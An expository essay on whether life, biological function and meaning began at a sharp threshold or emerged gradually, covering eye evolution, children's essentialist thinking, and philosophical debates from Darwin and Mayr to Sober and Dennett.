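# Essentialism, sharp thresholds and gradual emergence in the origin of function, life and meaning

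## What does it mean to ask where function, life or meaning began?

Living things have parts that do jobs, and some have states that are about the world around them. Yet all living things descend from matter that had neither. Some philosophers, biologists and chemists think there must have been a first living thing, a first part with a function and a first state that meant something, even if nobody ever identifies them. Others think that all three arose gradually and that the search for a first case rests on a mistake.

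The dispute is easier to follow along a single line of descent, such as the one from the chemistry of the early Earth to a fish with eyes. First, small molecules joined into longer ones, and some of these came together in proto-cells, simple structures with a primitive metabolism and some form of heredity. *Origin of Life* finds no single event among these steps that scientists recognise as the beginning of life. Later came the last universal common ancestor, the most recent ancestor of all cells now alive. *The nature of the last universal common ancestor* (Moody, Álvarez-Carretero and colleagues, 2024) estimates that it lived about 4.2 billion years ago, alongside other microbes, and had an early immune system and some 2,600 proteins, a number in the range of modern bacteria. Life had therefore begun well before this ancestor. Because it is also the oldest ancestor that biologists can reconstruct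 by comparing genomes, that method cannot reach the earlier steps, which are the ones in dispute.

Animals came billions of years later. Some early ones had cells with opsins, proteins that respond to light. Nilsson (2009), in *The evolution of eyes and visually guided behaviour*, raises the possibility that opsins descend from chemical receptors. Nilsson (2022), in *The Evolution of Visual Roles*, traces four stages in what followed. At first, a cell registers only how bright it is, which is enough to keep time with day and night. Then dark pigment shades one side of the cell, so the animal can find the light's direction by turning. Next, several shaded cells point in different directions, and the animal compares their signals to form a crude picture. Finally, in a few groups, the picture becomes good enough to pick out a predator or a meal from the background. *Neuronal connectome of a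 sensory-motor circuit for visual navigation*, a study of a marine worm larva with two-pixel vision, suggests that the first images were a dark field below and a bright one above.

The New York Times (2026) reported a proposal by Nilsson and others that traces vertebrate eyes back to a filter feeder of about 560 million years ago. The animal lived mostly buried in the sea floor and had one light-sensitive patch on top of its head. In this account, cups formed on either side of the patch, moved to the sides of the head and became the eyes of a fish. What remained on top became the pineal gland, which in humans sits deep in the brain and releases hormones according to the time of day. One outside expert found the idea compelling but thought the question was still open.

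The sentences "it is alive", "this part is for something" and "this state is about something" are all false of a pool of small molecules, and most people would call them all true of the fish. To ask where life, function or meaning began is to ask where on this line the corresponding sentence became true.

The word "alive" becomes hard to apply around the proto-cells. *‘Whole Organism’, Systems Biology, and Top-Down Criteria for Evaluating Scenarios* allows for "Pre-Darwinian Life", systems that one might view as alive although they could not yet reproduce, and describes the transition from chemistry to these systems as hard to define. Opsins illustrate a similar difficulty with function. Suppose a mutation altered a chemical receptor so that light activated it. In the first animal with the mutation, one might hesitate to say whether the receptor was for sensing light or just happened to react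 to it. Few would hesitate thousands of generations later, when larvae use the receptor to steer by light. It becomes hard to say whether a cell's state is about anything at about the same stage. When dusk changes the state of a light-sensitive cell, one could take that state to be about nightfall, about depth (deeper water is also darker), or about nothing, in which case it is merely an effect of dim light.

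### Function, life and meaning

A part's function is what it is for. A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping noise, but only pumping is its function. One influential account defines function historically, as the effect for which selection favoured a trait and which therefore explains why the trait is there. This is called a *selected-effect function*. Rival accounts are meant to capture the same distinction between a part's function and its other effects.

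Life has no agreed definition. Roughly, a living thing keeps itself going by taking in matter and energy, and it belongs to a line of things that reproduce and pass on their differences. Pre-Darwinian systems meet at most the first condition, so they are hard to classify.

In this debate, meaning is the property of being about something, as a belief, a map or a sentence is, rather than the purpose of existence. Philosophers call this property *intentionality*, a term that has no special connection with doing things on purpose. A road sign is about the bend ahead only because people gave it that use, so its intentionality is *derived*. *Original intentionality* does not come from anything else that already had intentionality. According to *teleosemantics*, a family of theories, what a state represents depends on the functions of the systems that produce or use it. If this is right, meaning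 cannot have begun before function.

Function and meaning allow for failure, but mere causes do not. A heart that has stopped pumping still has pumping as its function, which is why a doctor can say that something is wrong with it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* gives the similar example of the pineal gland, whose function is to secrete melatonin even in a person whose gland cannot secrete any. For meaning, the entry describes someone who glimpses a piece of crumpled paper in the wind and sees it as a cat slinking down the street. The mental state was aimed at the paper but its content was *cat*, so the person was in error. By contrast, if the wind had dropped, the paper would have lain still, but nothing would have malfunctioned or been mistaken.

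Failure implies a standard, and it may seem odd that a standard could arise from chemistry. Teleosemanticists reply that the standard is descriptive. The fact that hearts are for pumping implies nothing about what anyone ought to do. Even so, the origin question for function and meaning can now be stated definitely as the question of when something could first go wrong, since early in the line things merely happened or failed to happen.

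### Essences, and two kinds of gradualism

People who expect a first case often hold some form of *essentialism*, the view that each kind has a property that all and only its members must have, and that explains what they are like. In the standard example, an atom is hydrogen if and only if its nucleus has exactly one proton, and this explains much of how hydrogen behaves.

The seventeenth-century philosopher John Locke distinguished two sorts of essence, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Locke on Real Essence* explains. A *real essence* is the unknown inner constitution that causes a thing's observable qualities. A *nominal essence* is the abstract idea that defines a kind. Anyone can give "alive" a nominal essence by writing a definition as precise as they like, but an essentialist about life thinks that life also has a real essence to discover.

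But a kind can have an essence without having a sharp boundary. Stephens (2019), in *Biophilosophy*, points out that it could be unclear whether a second proton belongs to a nucleus, and so whether the atom is hydrogen or helium. The atom would then be a *borderline case*, one to which a word neither clearly applies nor clearly fails to apply, but chemists would still define elements by atomic number.

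"Gradualism" also has more than one meaning. *Gradualism about process* is the claim that something arose through many small steps. Godfrey-Smith (2021), in *Gradualism and the Evolution of Experience*, makes this claim about complex traits in general, which "do not jump into existence as wholes", and argues that if materialism is true, felt experience must have arisen gradually as well. The evidence for gradualism is good in the case of eyes. Living animals represent every intermediate stage of Nilsson's sequence, and each stage equips an animal for the next, so skipping one is practically inconceivable. In 1994 Nilsson and Susanne Pelger estimated that a light-sensitive patch could turn into an image-forming eye in a few hundred thousand years, although their model dealt only with the eye's shape. A process made of small steps need not be continuous. The size and shape of an eye vary almost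 continuously within a population, but a new version of an opsin differs from the old one by discrete mutations.

*Gradualism about category* is the claim that membership of a category such as "alive" or "meaningful" comes in degrees or has no sharp edge. It concerns how a concept fits the world, so one could hold it while knowing nothing about the order of events. It neither entails nor follows from the claim that a change happened gradually. A child grows by imperceptible amounts but still becomes taller than 120 centimetres at a particular moment. A windfall can change someone's bank balance overnight and leave it unclear whether that person is now rich. Inferring "there was no first living thing" from "life evolved in small steps" therefore requires a further premise, and philosophers who study vagueness disagree about whether a good one is available.

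Someone who accepts both gradualisms can still look for major steps. In *Towers and Trees in Cognitive Evolution*, Godfrey-Smith (2025) accepts that cognitive evolution branches and shifts gradually, then asks whether some especially important inventions might still fall into a natural order.

### Three things called a threshold

Writers on origins use "threshold" in at least three senses. One is a *boundary* between the things a concept applies to and the things it does not. Such a boundary can be hard to find, and baldness is the stock example. Some people are clearly bald and others clearly are not, but nobody can name the number of hairs that separates them. A person can also pass through the borderline cases without anything special happening to the scalp.

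Cooling water from 20 degrees Celsius to 10 only makes it colder, but cooling it by the same amount from 5 degrees to minus 5 normally turns it into ice. Zero degrees is a *dynamical threshold*, a value of some quantity at which a system's behaviour changes abruptly, and it would exist even if nobody had a word for ice. A liquid layer heated from below also has a threshold. The liquid does not circulate when the bottom is only slightly warmer than the top, but convection begins once the temperature difference passes a certain value. *How and why kinetics, thermodynamics, and chemistry induce the logic* takes this as a model and proposes that the origin of life required a comparable threshold in free energy, the energy available to drive reactions. Another candidate is the error threshold, which *Biomathematical enzyme kinetics model of prebiotic autocatalytic RNA networks* lists among the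 hurdles on the way to life. If copying errors exceed a critical rate, even the fittest replicators die out.

The voting age is a *cutoff*, a line that people choose for a practical purpose. Where it is 18, citizens' judgement does not suddenly change on their 18th birthday. Legislators needed a line that officials could apply, and they could have picked 16 or 21 without getting any fact about maturity wrong.

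A threshold in one of these senses need not be a threshold in another. Freezing has a dynamical threshold, but a bucket of slush is a borderline case of frozen water. An insurer that paid for wigs only below a certain hair count would have a cutoff, but would not have discovered where baldness starts. The voting age is sharp, but it marks neither a jump in anyone's development nor the edge of the concept "mature".

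Real cases can mix the senses. The 2009 paper counted a single shaded receptor on a scanning body as visual, and reserved "true spatial vision" for animals that compare signals from two or more receptors facing different ways. In the 2022 paper, Nilsson starts "true vision" at that comparison, so a single shaded receptor does not qualify. The difference is partly a choice about a word, but comparing signals also takes new nerve circuits and lets an animal do new things, so the later line is hardly arbitrary.

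The same care applies to life. Suppose a chemist shows that a mixture abruptly begins to sustain its own reactions once it contains enough kinds of molecule. That would be a dynamical threshold, but the experiment alone could not establish whether the mixture was then alive, because that depends on where the concept of life has its boundary. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on life, many researchers believe that their work requires a rigorous demarcation of life, and a definition may help in fields such as astrobiology and synthetic biology. Some of these researchers may need only a cutoff. For example, a team that sends a probe to another planet has to decide which instrument readings will count as a positive result, but it can do that without settling what life is.

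### The positions

One position is that a sharp boundary exists and that inquiry can find it. In *Constraint Closure Drove Major Transitions in the Origins of Life*, Lehman and Kauffman (2021) argue that at least three distinct events led to life. They describe the first as a phase transition in which a sufficiently diverse mixture of molecules became a network of reactions catalysed by its own members. A finding like this would support the position, but anyone looking for a single first moment would still have to choose among the events.

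One can also hold that the boundary exists but cannot be found. On this view, there was a first living thing, but no evidence could ever show which it was.

Others deny that there is any line. Richard Dawkins, writing on the website Edge, insists that exact intermediates must have existed and that no *Australopithecus* mother ever bore a *Homo* child. The philosopher Daniel Dennett, quoted in Philosophy News, writes that there are "no secret facts" to settle where one species ends and another begins. Both are talking about species, and applying their point to life or meaning takes further argument. Dupré (2025) addresses life directly and expects no definition of it to succeed. Dupré also observes that processes can lack determinate boundaries. A storm, for example, may be counted and named although nobody could say exactly where it began or ended.

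The remaining position is that the question is badly posed. Szostak (2012), in *Attempts to Define Life Do Not Help to Understand the Origin*, regards definitions of life as irrelevant to research on how it arose. The transition from chemistry to biology had many stages, and researchers can study each one without deciding where life starts. *Can the Timing of the Origin of Life Be Inferred from Trends* summarises a scheme by Christophe Malaterre and colleagues that divides the problem differently, asking separately whether the transition could happen naturally, whether a proposed account fits what is known of the early Earth, and how closely the product must resemble life as we know it.

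Denying that there was a boundary is different from rejecting the question of where it lies, though the two can sound alike. Someone who says there was no first living thing has answered the question, and has to explain how "alive" can be true of a bacterium and false of a puddle with no line anywhere between them. Rejecting the question instead requires proposing better ones. A philosopher can also take different positions on the three origins, and could consistently hold that life shades off into chemistry but that meaning began at a definite point.

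## Why do people expect a sharp line?

Many people feel sure there was a first living thing before they have heard any argument for it. This may be partly because of how humans think about categories, which psychologists have studied in young children for some forty years. Philosophers have also given reasons for expecting a sharp line. Those reasons need separate treatment, because a reason can be good even if the person giving it is biased.

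### Hidden natures

In 1989 Douglas Medin and Andrew Ortony proposed that people act as if their concepts contained "essence placeholders". People assume, for example, that an underlying nature makes tigers what they are, usually without any idea what that nature is. This tendency, called *psychological essentialism*, could exist even if tigers had no essence. Gelman (2025), in *Childhood Essentialism*, compares the search for it to the search for distant planets, which astronomers infer from their pull on nearby stars. Researchers cannot ask a four-year-old to name the essence of a dog, so they ask children about strange cases and study their answers.

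Frank Keil published the best-known case in 1989. Children hear a story in which doctors shave a raccoon, dye it black, bleach a white stripe down its back and implant a sac of "super smelly stuff". The children are then asked whether the animal is now a skunk or a raccoon. In a parallel story, the doctors saw up a coffeepot and turn it into a bird feeder. According to JoVE's *Categories and Inductive Inferences*, a teaching demonstration of the experiment, children of five, seven and nine typically agree that the coffeepot has become a bird feeder. With the raccoon, five-year-olds waver or say it is a skunk, and older children increasingly insist it is still a raccoon.

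Asplin (1998), in *Children's and adults' ability to generalize properties to novel objects*, repeated the experiment with 15 seven-year-olds, 15 ten-year-olds and 15 adults. Keil's interviewer had known the hypothesis and questioned the children freely, which could have nudged them towards the expected answer, so Asplin used a fixed script and an interviewer who did not know what the study was testing. A score of 1 meant that the participant thought the thing had changed kind, and 3 that it had not. For familiar animals and plants the average again rose with age, from 1.02 at seven to 1.35 at ten and 1.78 in adults, while everyone thought that the artifacts had changed. Even the adults said "skunk" more often than "raccoon", but they averaged 2.27 when asked what kind of offspring the animal would have. Some people apparently name the animal by its looks while believing that something underneath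 has stayed the same.

Gelman and Wellman (1991), in *Insides and essences*, suspected that Keil's question was too hard for young children, since even philosophers disagree about when a thing changes its identity. They asked 17 four-year-olds and 14 five-year-olds whether a dog without its blood and bones, or without its fur, would still be a dog and could still bark and eat dog food. Across seven such items, the children said the thing would no longer be what it was in 72% of cases when it lost its insides, 35% when it lost its outer layer and 12% when it only moved. The comparison is uneven because blood and bones make up much more of a dog than fur does. The answers followed the same pattern for the items that weren't animals, which included a book, a pencil and a car. The experiment shows that young children care about hidden parts, but it doesn't show that they believe species have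 essences.

Adoption stories come closer to revealing such a belief. In one, a newborn calf goes to live on a pig farm and never sees another cow. In another, a rabbit grows up among monkeys, and preschoolers generally still expect it to prefer carrots to bananas. Gelman reports that children essentialise animals in every society where researchers have looked, and Shtulman cites such beliefs among Yukatek Maya and Brazilian children. Ideas about what carries the essence vary more between communities. Waxman, Medin and Ross told adoption stories in four North American communities in *Folkbiological reasoning from a cross-cultural developmental perspective*, and Menominee children were more likely than the others to think that blood carries it. Beliefs about human groups vary most. Essentialism about race increases with age among children in the United States but decreases with age in Israel.

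### From hidden natures to sharp edges

As with hydrogen, a category can have a hidden nature without a sharp boundary. Gelman points out that people essentialise kinship even though being a cousin is a matter of degree. Psychologists have therefore tested beliefs about boundaries separately from beliefs about hidden natures.

*Five-year-olds' beliefs about the discreteness of category boundaries for animals and artifacts* (Rhodes and Gelman, 2009) found that children tended to reject the idea that something could be "sort of a bird" but accepted that something could be "sort of a tool". Adults show a similar difference. In *Domain differences in absolute judgments of category membership* (1999), 42 adults judged 293 animals and artifacts. They gave more all-or-nothing answers about whether an animal belonged to a category than about how typical it was, but did not do so for artifacts.

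Whether something belongs to a category is easy to confuse with how typical it is. A category can have a sharp boundary even if some members seem better examples than others. In a 1983 experiment that Asplin describes, people rated 3 a better example of an odd number than 447, yet all of them said it made no sense to ask to what degree 447 was odd. More than half thought it did make sense to ask to what degree something was a fruit.

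Kalish (1992), in *A Re-examination of Graded Membership in Animal and Artifact Categories*, separated the two and still found graded answers about animals. Of 19 undergraduates, about 40% gave a graded answer on whether a penguin is a bird, and fewer than 10% did for a hummingbird. Another 20 read about two people who disagreed over how to classify a strange creature. When the disagreement was about whether it was a lizard, 42% thought both sides could have a case, compared with 20% when it was about whether it was a dog. Kalish suggested that people may be switching between several criteria, such as a biologist's and one based on appearance, each of which could be sharp.

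Verges (2005), in *Perceived Subjectivity and Gradedness of Artifactual and Natural Categories*, also found that people made more all-or-nothing judgements about categories they regarded as matters of fact, and more graded judgements about those they regarded as matters of opinion. This may help to explain why people seem to expect a sharp boundary for "alive" but not for "furniture". Even firm answers can change, though. According to a textbook chapter, *5.2 Nature of Categories*, people who answered questions such as "Is an olive a fruit?" twice, two weeks apart, changed their minds on up to 22% of borderline items.

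These experiments deal with birds and tools, so applying them to the origin of life requires extrapolation. The closest evidence comes from infants, who according to Gelman treat the boundary between inanimate objects and agents as impossible to cross. Shtulman and Schulz (2008), in *The Relation Between Essentialist Beliefs and Evolutionary Reasoning*, tested 43 children aged four to nine, along with adults. Both groups greatly underestimated how much the members of a species vary. Those who underestimated variation were also more likely to misunderstand evolution, for instance by thinking that a species adapts because individual animals change during their lives. This is a correlation, but a causal link is plausible because natural selection requires differences between members of a species, as Emmons and Kelemen (2015) explain. Gelman adds that someone who believes in absolute boundaries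 between species will find it hard to accept intermediate forms. The habit can change, though, since children aged five to eight can learn natural selection from simple instruction.

Some researchers doubt that essences have any special place in children's thinking. Noyes and Keil (2020), in *There is no privileged link between kinds and essences early in development*, told 240 American children about an invented social group, using general statements of the same form as "Boys like blue". The four- and five-year-olds attributed the group's traits to upbringing. Older children inferred an essence when the traits were biological and upbringing when they were cultural. Keil helped start the field, but this result about social groups may not apply to animals such as raccoons. For natural substances, *Water Is and Is Not H2O, Depending on Who You Ask* describes the evidence that people use concepts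 flexibly as hard to reconcile with psychological essentialism. *To Be or Not to Be* (2026) presented transformation stories to 189 children and adults, who judged foods differently from other things. The expectation of a hidden nature with a sharp boundary seems to be widespread, but people apply it selectively and can often set it aside.

### The philosophers' reasons

One reason people expect a sharp line is an ideal of definition that goes back to Plato's dialogues, in which Socrates asks what all pious acts have in common and does not accept a list of examples. On this ideal, understanding a concept means knowing conditions that are *necessary* (everything the concept applies to meets them) and together *sufficient* (the concept applies to everything that meets them). For example, an odd number is a whole number that leaves a remainder of one when divided by two. This boundary is sharp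 because every whole number either leaves a remainder of one or does not. But if a bachelor is an unmarried adult man, "bachelor" is as vague as "adult", and a definition of life as self-sustaining chemistry would be no sharper than "self-sustaining". The ideal therefore supports a real difference between what a concept applies to and what it does not, but it supports a sharp boundary only where the defining terms are exact.

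In 1903 Gottlob Frege, the founder of modern logic, required a definition to settle, for every object, whether it falls under the concept. He compared a concept without a sharp boundary to a region without one, which would not really be a region. He worried that the laws of logic would fail for such concepts, since a borderline case seems to be an exception to the law that everything either is or is not F. How to answer this direct argument for sharp boundaries is a central question in the philosophy of vagueness. But Frege was setting a standard for concepts fit for logic, and he did not think that everyday words met it. A biologist could meet this standard by stipulating an exact meaning for "alive", without finding any dynamical threshold.

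People may also expect a sharp line because function and meaning involve standards. A chess move is either legal or illegal, and it is hard to see how a rule could half apply. If the standard for a heart works the same way, there should have been a first body part that could fail. This reasoning does support a difference in kind between a heart that stops and a wind that drops, since only the heart has failed. It is less clear that the reasoning supports a sharp start, because rules can come into force gradually. Queuing at a bus stop can turn from a habit into an obligation over several years, and we need not suppose that pushing in became wrong on a particular morning.

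People also fear a regress, because if every meaning came from an earlier meaning, it seems that meaning could never have begun. Avoiding the regress requires a source of meaning, but that source can emerge gradually. French speakers learn French from other French speakers, and the chain of teachers goes back to people who spoke Latin, but few linguists would look for the first French speaker.

Finally, where a line falls can matter a great deal morally. Whether doctors may remove a patient's organs depends on whether the patient is dead, and many people think the ethics of abortion depends on when a person begins to exist. They would like a fact to settle the question, but wanting one is not evidence that it exists. If moral status were all-or-nothing and depended only on life or personhood, that fact would have to be sharp too. If moral status comes in degrees, a graded fact would be enough,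 and hospitals and courts could adopt a cutoff where they need a definite rule.

### Dawkins's charge

Richard Dawkins, in his Edge essay arguing that there was never a first *Homo*, attributes the demand for sharp lines to a single failing, "the tyranny of the discontinuous mind". He traces it to Plato, for whom a perfect circle exists only in the abstract and a circle drawn in sand is an imperfect version of it. Dawkins sees the same mistake in arguments over whether a fossil is "really" *Homo*, in official forms that make people of mixed ancestry tick one box, in the poverty line and in the American Electoral College. He writes that "only a mind infected with essentialism would ask such questions" as when an embryo becomes a person or when a brain-dead patient dies.

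The experiments support part of this. Many people draw sharper boundaries around living kinds than the biology warrants, and they do the same with race. Gelman cites a survey in which most Americans agreed that two people of the same race are always more alike genetically than two people of different races, which is false. But Plato is unlikely to be the cause, because preschoolers essentialise animals even in societies with no Western philosophy. His influence may still have mattered to the history of science. Ernst Mayr believed it did, and credited Darwin with freeing biology from "the paralyzing grip of essentialism" (quoted in Barrett, *Darwin and essentialism in biology*).

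Dawkins's examples are also too varied for essentialism to explain them all. The poverty line is a cutoff that officials can set while knowing that incomes vary continuously. The rule that gives all of a state's electoral votes to one candidate is also a cutoff, however unfair it may be. A surgeon who asks whether a brain-dead patient counts as dead may want only to know what the law allows. Even real essentialist thinking is less unified than the word "infected" implies. Gelman notes that adults' essentialist beliefs divide into at least two or three separate factors, so a person might believe in hidden natures without insisting on sharp boundaries.

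Most of the philosophers' reasons for expecting a sharp line are not open to the charge of essentialism. Frege's demand for sharp boundaries comes from logic and would apply equally to "bald" and "heap", though nobody thinks baldness or heaps have essences. Someone can also accept every intermediate form that Dawkins describes and still believe there was a first living thing, which nobody could ever identify. The wish for a moral fact is more open to the charge, because people can mistake a need for certainty for a reason to expect a sharp line.

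Even if psychology fully explained why people expect a sharp line, there could still be one. Quillien, in *Psychological essentialism from first principles*, treats essentialist intuitions as a by-product of adaptations for *induction*, the step from observed cases to unobserved ones. Intuitions with that origin will sometimes be right. For example, a child who assumes that all gold has something hidden in common, beneath its colour and shine, is right, and chemists have found out what it is.

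Such an explanation can weaken the intuition as evidence. If people would feel that there must be a line whether or not there was one, as the race survey suggests they sometimes do, we can learn little about proto-cells from the feeling. The same applies to gradualists, whose sense that a thing can obviously be "sort of alive" also has a psychological history. An argument such as Frege's does not rest on the feeling that there must be a line, so it has to be answered on its merits.

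## Did Darwin's theory refute essentialism?

Chemists found out what all gold has in common, but most philosophers of biology think nobody will find anything similar for tigers, and many credit Darwin with showing why. Species were once the standard examples of natural kinds, groupings that exist in nature whether or not anyone recognises them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Kinds*, the chemical elements now fill that role. If Darwin's theory showed that species have no essences, the same reasoning might show that life, function and meaning have none either. Whether it does depends on which part of the theory counts against species having essences.

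### Small steps and convenient names

In *On the Origin of Species* (1859), Darwin claimed that natural selection works only by accumulating slight inherited differences, each useful to the organism that has it. He wrote that his theory would "absolutely break down" if anyone found a complex organ that "numerous, successive, slight modifications" could not have produced.

If species change by small steps, two species that descend from one must once have been varieties of it, and naturalists who came across them partway would disagree about what to call them. Darwin found many such disagreements. In the most variable groups of British plants, the botanist Charles Babington counted 251 species and George Bentham only 112. Darwin concluded that "species" was a term "arbitrarily given for the sake of convenience" to sets of similar individuals, and he looked forward to the end of the "vain search"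 for its essence.

Babington and Bentham disagreed about rank, meaning whether two sorts of plant were different enough to count as two species. Geographers can likewise disagree about whether a place is a town or a village while agreeing about which houses belong to it. So someone could accept everything Darwin wrote about the term "species" and still believe that something makes a tiger a tiger.

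### The standard argument

In the mid-twentieth century, the biologist Ernst Mayr made the best-known case against essences. He contrasted *typologists*, who take the type to be real and regard each animal's departures from it as imperfections, with *population thinkers*, who take the differences between individuals to be real and the average to be an abstraction. Mayr argued that natural selection makes sense only to a population thinker, because selection requires differences between individuals.

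In 1965 the philosopher David Hull stated the case more logically. An essentialist defines a species by properties that are individually necessary and jointly sufficient for belonging to it. But species change gradually, so whatever properties the essentialist picks, no point in the lineage marks where one definition stops applying and the next starts. Essences need sharp boundaries, so species have no essences. An essentialist could escape by denying that species evolve or that they are real. Louis Agassiz, one of Darwin's leading opponents, had exploited this dilemma in 1860 when he asked how species could vary if they did not exist. Hull preferred to give up strict definitions and let a species name apply to anything with enough of a cluster of traits.

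Okasha reports in *Darwinian Metaphysics* that biologists and philosophers of biology almost universally accepted Mayr's attack, and quotes the philosopher Elliott Sober's 1994 remark that essentialism about species was "a dead issue". Sober also rejected essentialism, but had argued in 1980 that gradual change was the wrong reason to do so.

### Dennett's extension to minds

Daniel Dennett extended the argument well beyond species in his 2016 chapter "Darwin and the Overdue Demise of Essentialism". In *How Biology Shapes Philosophy*, a review of the volume containing the chapter, Pence calls it a kind of manifesto. Dennett thought that philosophers should treat "believer", "conscious" and "understands" as biologists treat species, and stop assuming that each term must either apply or not. In earlier work he used "sorta" for the cases in between. A small child who says that Daddy is a doctor,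 but has only a hazy idea of what doctors do, sorta understands what she is saying.

According to Stephens, Dennett used this to cast doubt on a common form of argument, in which a philosopher lists two alternatives and draws the same conclusion from each. A famous example, though not one that Stephens gives, is the argument in Plato's *Meno* that inquiry is pointless, because either you know what you are looking for or you do not. If you know, you do not need to look, and if you do not, you will not recognise it when you find it. The argument fails once we allow that people can partly know what they are looking for, as detectives usually do.

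Dennett was right that philosophers who rely on such arguments need to defend their all-or-nothing premise. But the chapter's title implies a larger claim, which depends on whether blurred boundaries count against essences.

### Sober on elements and types

Sober's paper, "Evolution, Population Thinking, and Essentialism", starts from the fact that chemical elements can also turn into one another. In 1919 Ernest Rutherford fired alpha particles, each made of two protons and two neutrons, into nitrogen. Patrick Blackett later showed that some nitrogen nuclei had absorbed a particle, thrown out a proton and become oxygen. Nobody concluded that nitrogen has no essence. Its essence is its atomic number, 7 (Sober's paper misprints this as 14), and a nucleus stops being nitrogen when it no longer has seven protons. So the fact that one species can turn into another is not by itself evidence against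 essences either.

Hull's argument relied on species changing gradually. But Sober pointed out that a nucleus changing from nitrogen to oxygen may also pass through a borderline state. Atomic number still explains how the nitrogen behaved before and how the oxygen behaves afterwards. The essentialist only has to accept that "has seven protons" is vague wherever "is nitrogen" is vague. In the same way, if the essence of tigers were a certain genetic make-up, it could be unclear whether some ancestor of tigers had it. Hull needed the premise that essences have sharp boundaries, but the definition of an essence doesn't require this.

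Aristotle, whom Mayr and Hull treated as a founder of essentialism, did not require sharp boundaries between kinds. In the *History of Animals* he wrote that nature proceeds "little by little from things lifeless to animal life", so that nobody can fix the exact line between them. He added that one would not know whether to classify some things in the sea as animals or plants. Aristotle thought that these categories shaded into one another, but not that any of the forms had descended from the others. His view still shows that a philosopher can believe in both essences and continuity.

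Sober also did not base his case against essentialism on the fact that nobody has found a trait shared by all tigers and nothing else. Chemists believed in elements long before anyone knew about protons, and an essentialist could reasonably reply that such a trait may yet be found.

Sober thought evolutionary theory refuted a way of explaining variety that he called the *natural state model*. For Aristotle, a stone's natural place is the centre of the universe, and a stone stays on a shelf only because the shelf holds it up. Sober found the same pattern in Aristotle's biology. Each kind of animal has a form that its members will reach if nothing interferes. When a cow bears a two-headed calf, or a child does not resemble its parents, something has interfered. Someone who thinks this way can accept that no two cows are alike, because each cow is the result of the type plus some interference.

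Statistics at first seemed to support the model. In the 1840s Adolphe Quetelet studied the chest measurements of more than 5,000 Scottish soldiers and found that they formed the same bell-shaped curve as repeated measurements of a single object. He took this to mean that the average man was nature's intended form and that individuals differed from it by accident. Francis Galton kept the curve but dropped the idea of an intended form. He treated individual differences as causes rather than errors, using the variation among parents to help explain the variation among their children.

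Genetics then left the type with no explanatory role. Maize plants with identical genes grow to different heights at different temperatures. A biologist can plot height against temperature, but no point on the graph is the height the plants would reach without interference, since a plant has to grow at some temperature. Similarly, population genetics describes how common each variant of a gene is and how that changes, but it does not treat any variant as the true one from which the others deviate.

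This is a better argument than Hull's, and it barely depends on gradual change. If new species had always appeared in a single leap, but individuals still varied and inherited their differences as they do now, the natural state model would be just as wrong.

### Stephens's criticism and what Dennett could reply

Stephens uses Sober's point against Dennett. Dennett asked whether there are "interesting epistemic states that are almost knowledge". Stephens answers that there are, since being very nearly certain of something is close to knowing it, but that knowledge could still have an essence which such states just miss. Dennett also criticised an argument against free will for assuming that only "absolute responsibility" would be worth having. Stephens agrees, but points out that many philosophers reject such arguments without appealing to Darwin. He suspects that the biology contributes little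 to the argument, and recalls the philosopher Lawrence Sklar's warning of "metaphysics in, metaphysics out" to people who look for metaphysics in physics. In *How Biology Shapes Philosophy*, the introduction to the volume containing Dennett's chapter, Smith accepts the general point that biological premises alone cannot entail philosophical conclusions.

Dennett could reply that the comparison with elements is misleading. The number of protons in a nucleus is unclear for only a tiny fraction of a second, and almost every nucleus has a definite number. If Dennett is right about minds, intermediate cases have existed for hundreds of millions of years, and many are alive today. Atomic number also counts as the essence of an element because it explains a great deal of chemistry, whereas nobody has found a property that does the same for belief.

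Someone who gives up essences can still draw distinctions. In a reply to the philosopher Hayley Clatterbuck, Dennett (2018) says he wants to keep gradualism while marking "landmark differences" between kinds of mind. Darwin and the psychologist B. F. Skinner both thought that simple learning by association, suitably expanded, could account for everything from fish to humans. Dennett instead separated animals that learn only by trying things out from those that can first test an action in their heads, and he admitted that such divisions were idealised.

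Finally, Dennett could refuse to treat the feeling that belief must be all-or-nothing as evidence. In *Science as Intuition Pump*, Williams and Barwich describe how he handled a similar dispute about the private, indescribable qualities that experience seems to have. He agreed with his critics about how experience seems, but not about how a theory should treat those appearances.

These replies are reasonable, but most of them no longer depend on gradual evolution. If belief has no essence, that is because no single property explains what believers are like, and we could discover this without knowing whether minds evolved slowly or quickly. Gradual evolution gives us a reason to expect intermediate cases, but Stephens is right that these are compatible with an essence.

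### If evolution goes in jumps

In 1972 the palaeontologists Niles Eldredge and Stephen Jay Gould proposed the theory of *punctuated equilibrium*. They argued that most species in the fossil record change little for millions of years, and that most change happens when a small population branches off, over a period too short to leave many fossils. The theory does not support sharp boundaries between species, because a geologically short period can be tens of thousands of years. That is time for thousands of generations, each very like the one before, so a missing fossil is no evidence that a mother and her offspring ever belonged to different species.

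The theory does affect how common borderline cases are. If a species is stable for most of its existence, nearly all its members clearly belong to it, just as nearly all nitrogen nuclei are clearly nitrogen. This slightly weakens the reply that elements are a misleading comparison, at least for species.

Some plant species arise abruptly. When two species cross and the hybrid's chromosomes double, its descendants may be fertile with one another but unable to breed successfully with either parent species. At least two new species of goatsbeard, a relative of the dandelion, arose this way in the north-western United States in the twentieth century. Their boundaries are about as sharp as any in biology, but this does not give them essences in the sense relevant here. The doubled chromosomes explain why the plants do not breed with their parent species, but only partly explain their other traits.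 So it seems a kind can start abruptly without having an essence. Nitrogen is the opposite case, since it can have an essence even though its boundary is not perfectly sharp.

### Clusters and inner natures

The philosopher Richard Boyd tried to keep what was useful in natural kinds without requiring a property that every member shares. On his account, a kind is a *homeostatic property cluster*, a set of properties that tend to occur together because some mechanism keeps them together. Tigers tend to have stripes, claws and a taste for meat because they breed with one another, share ancestors and face similar pressures. A stripeless tiger is still a tiger. A cluster can have vague boundaries and can change over time.

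Boyd's account of a species as a cluster of similarities held together by underlying mechanisms explains why knowing that an animal is a tiger tells us so much about it. The account has more trouble with species whose members differ systematically. A caterpillar resembles the caterpillars of other species more than it resembles the butterfly it will become, so similarity alone would put it in the wrong group. Biologists group it with the butterfly because of descent and development. Boyd could reply that these are among the mechanisms that hold the cluster together, but then the mechanisms seem to determine an animal's species more than the similarities do.

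Many philosophers have concluded that descent determines which species an organism belongs to. In *Historical biological essentialism*, Devitt (2018) describes the consensus as the view that a species' essence is wholly relational, and in particular historical. On this view, an animal is a wolf because of its place in a family tree, and an exact copy of a wolf with no wolf ancestors would not be a wolf. Much of the "anti-essentialist" consensus therefore rejects inner essences, not all essences.

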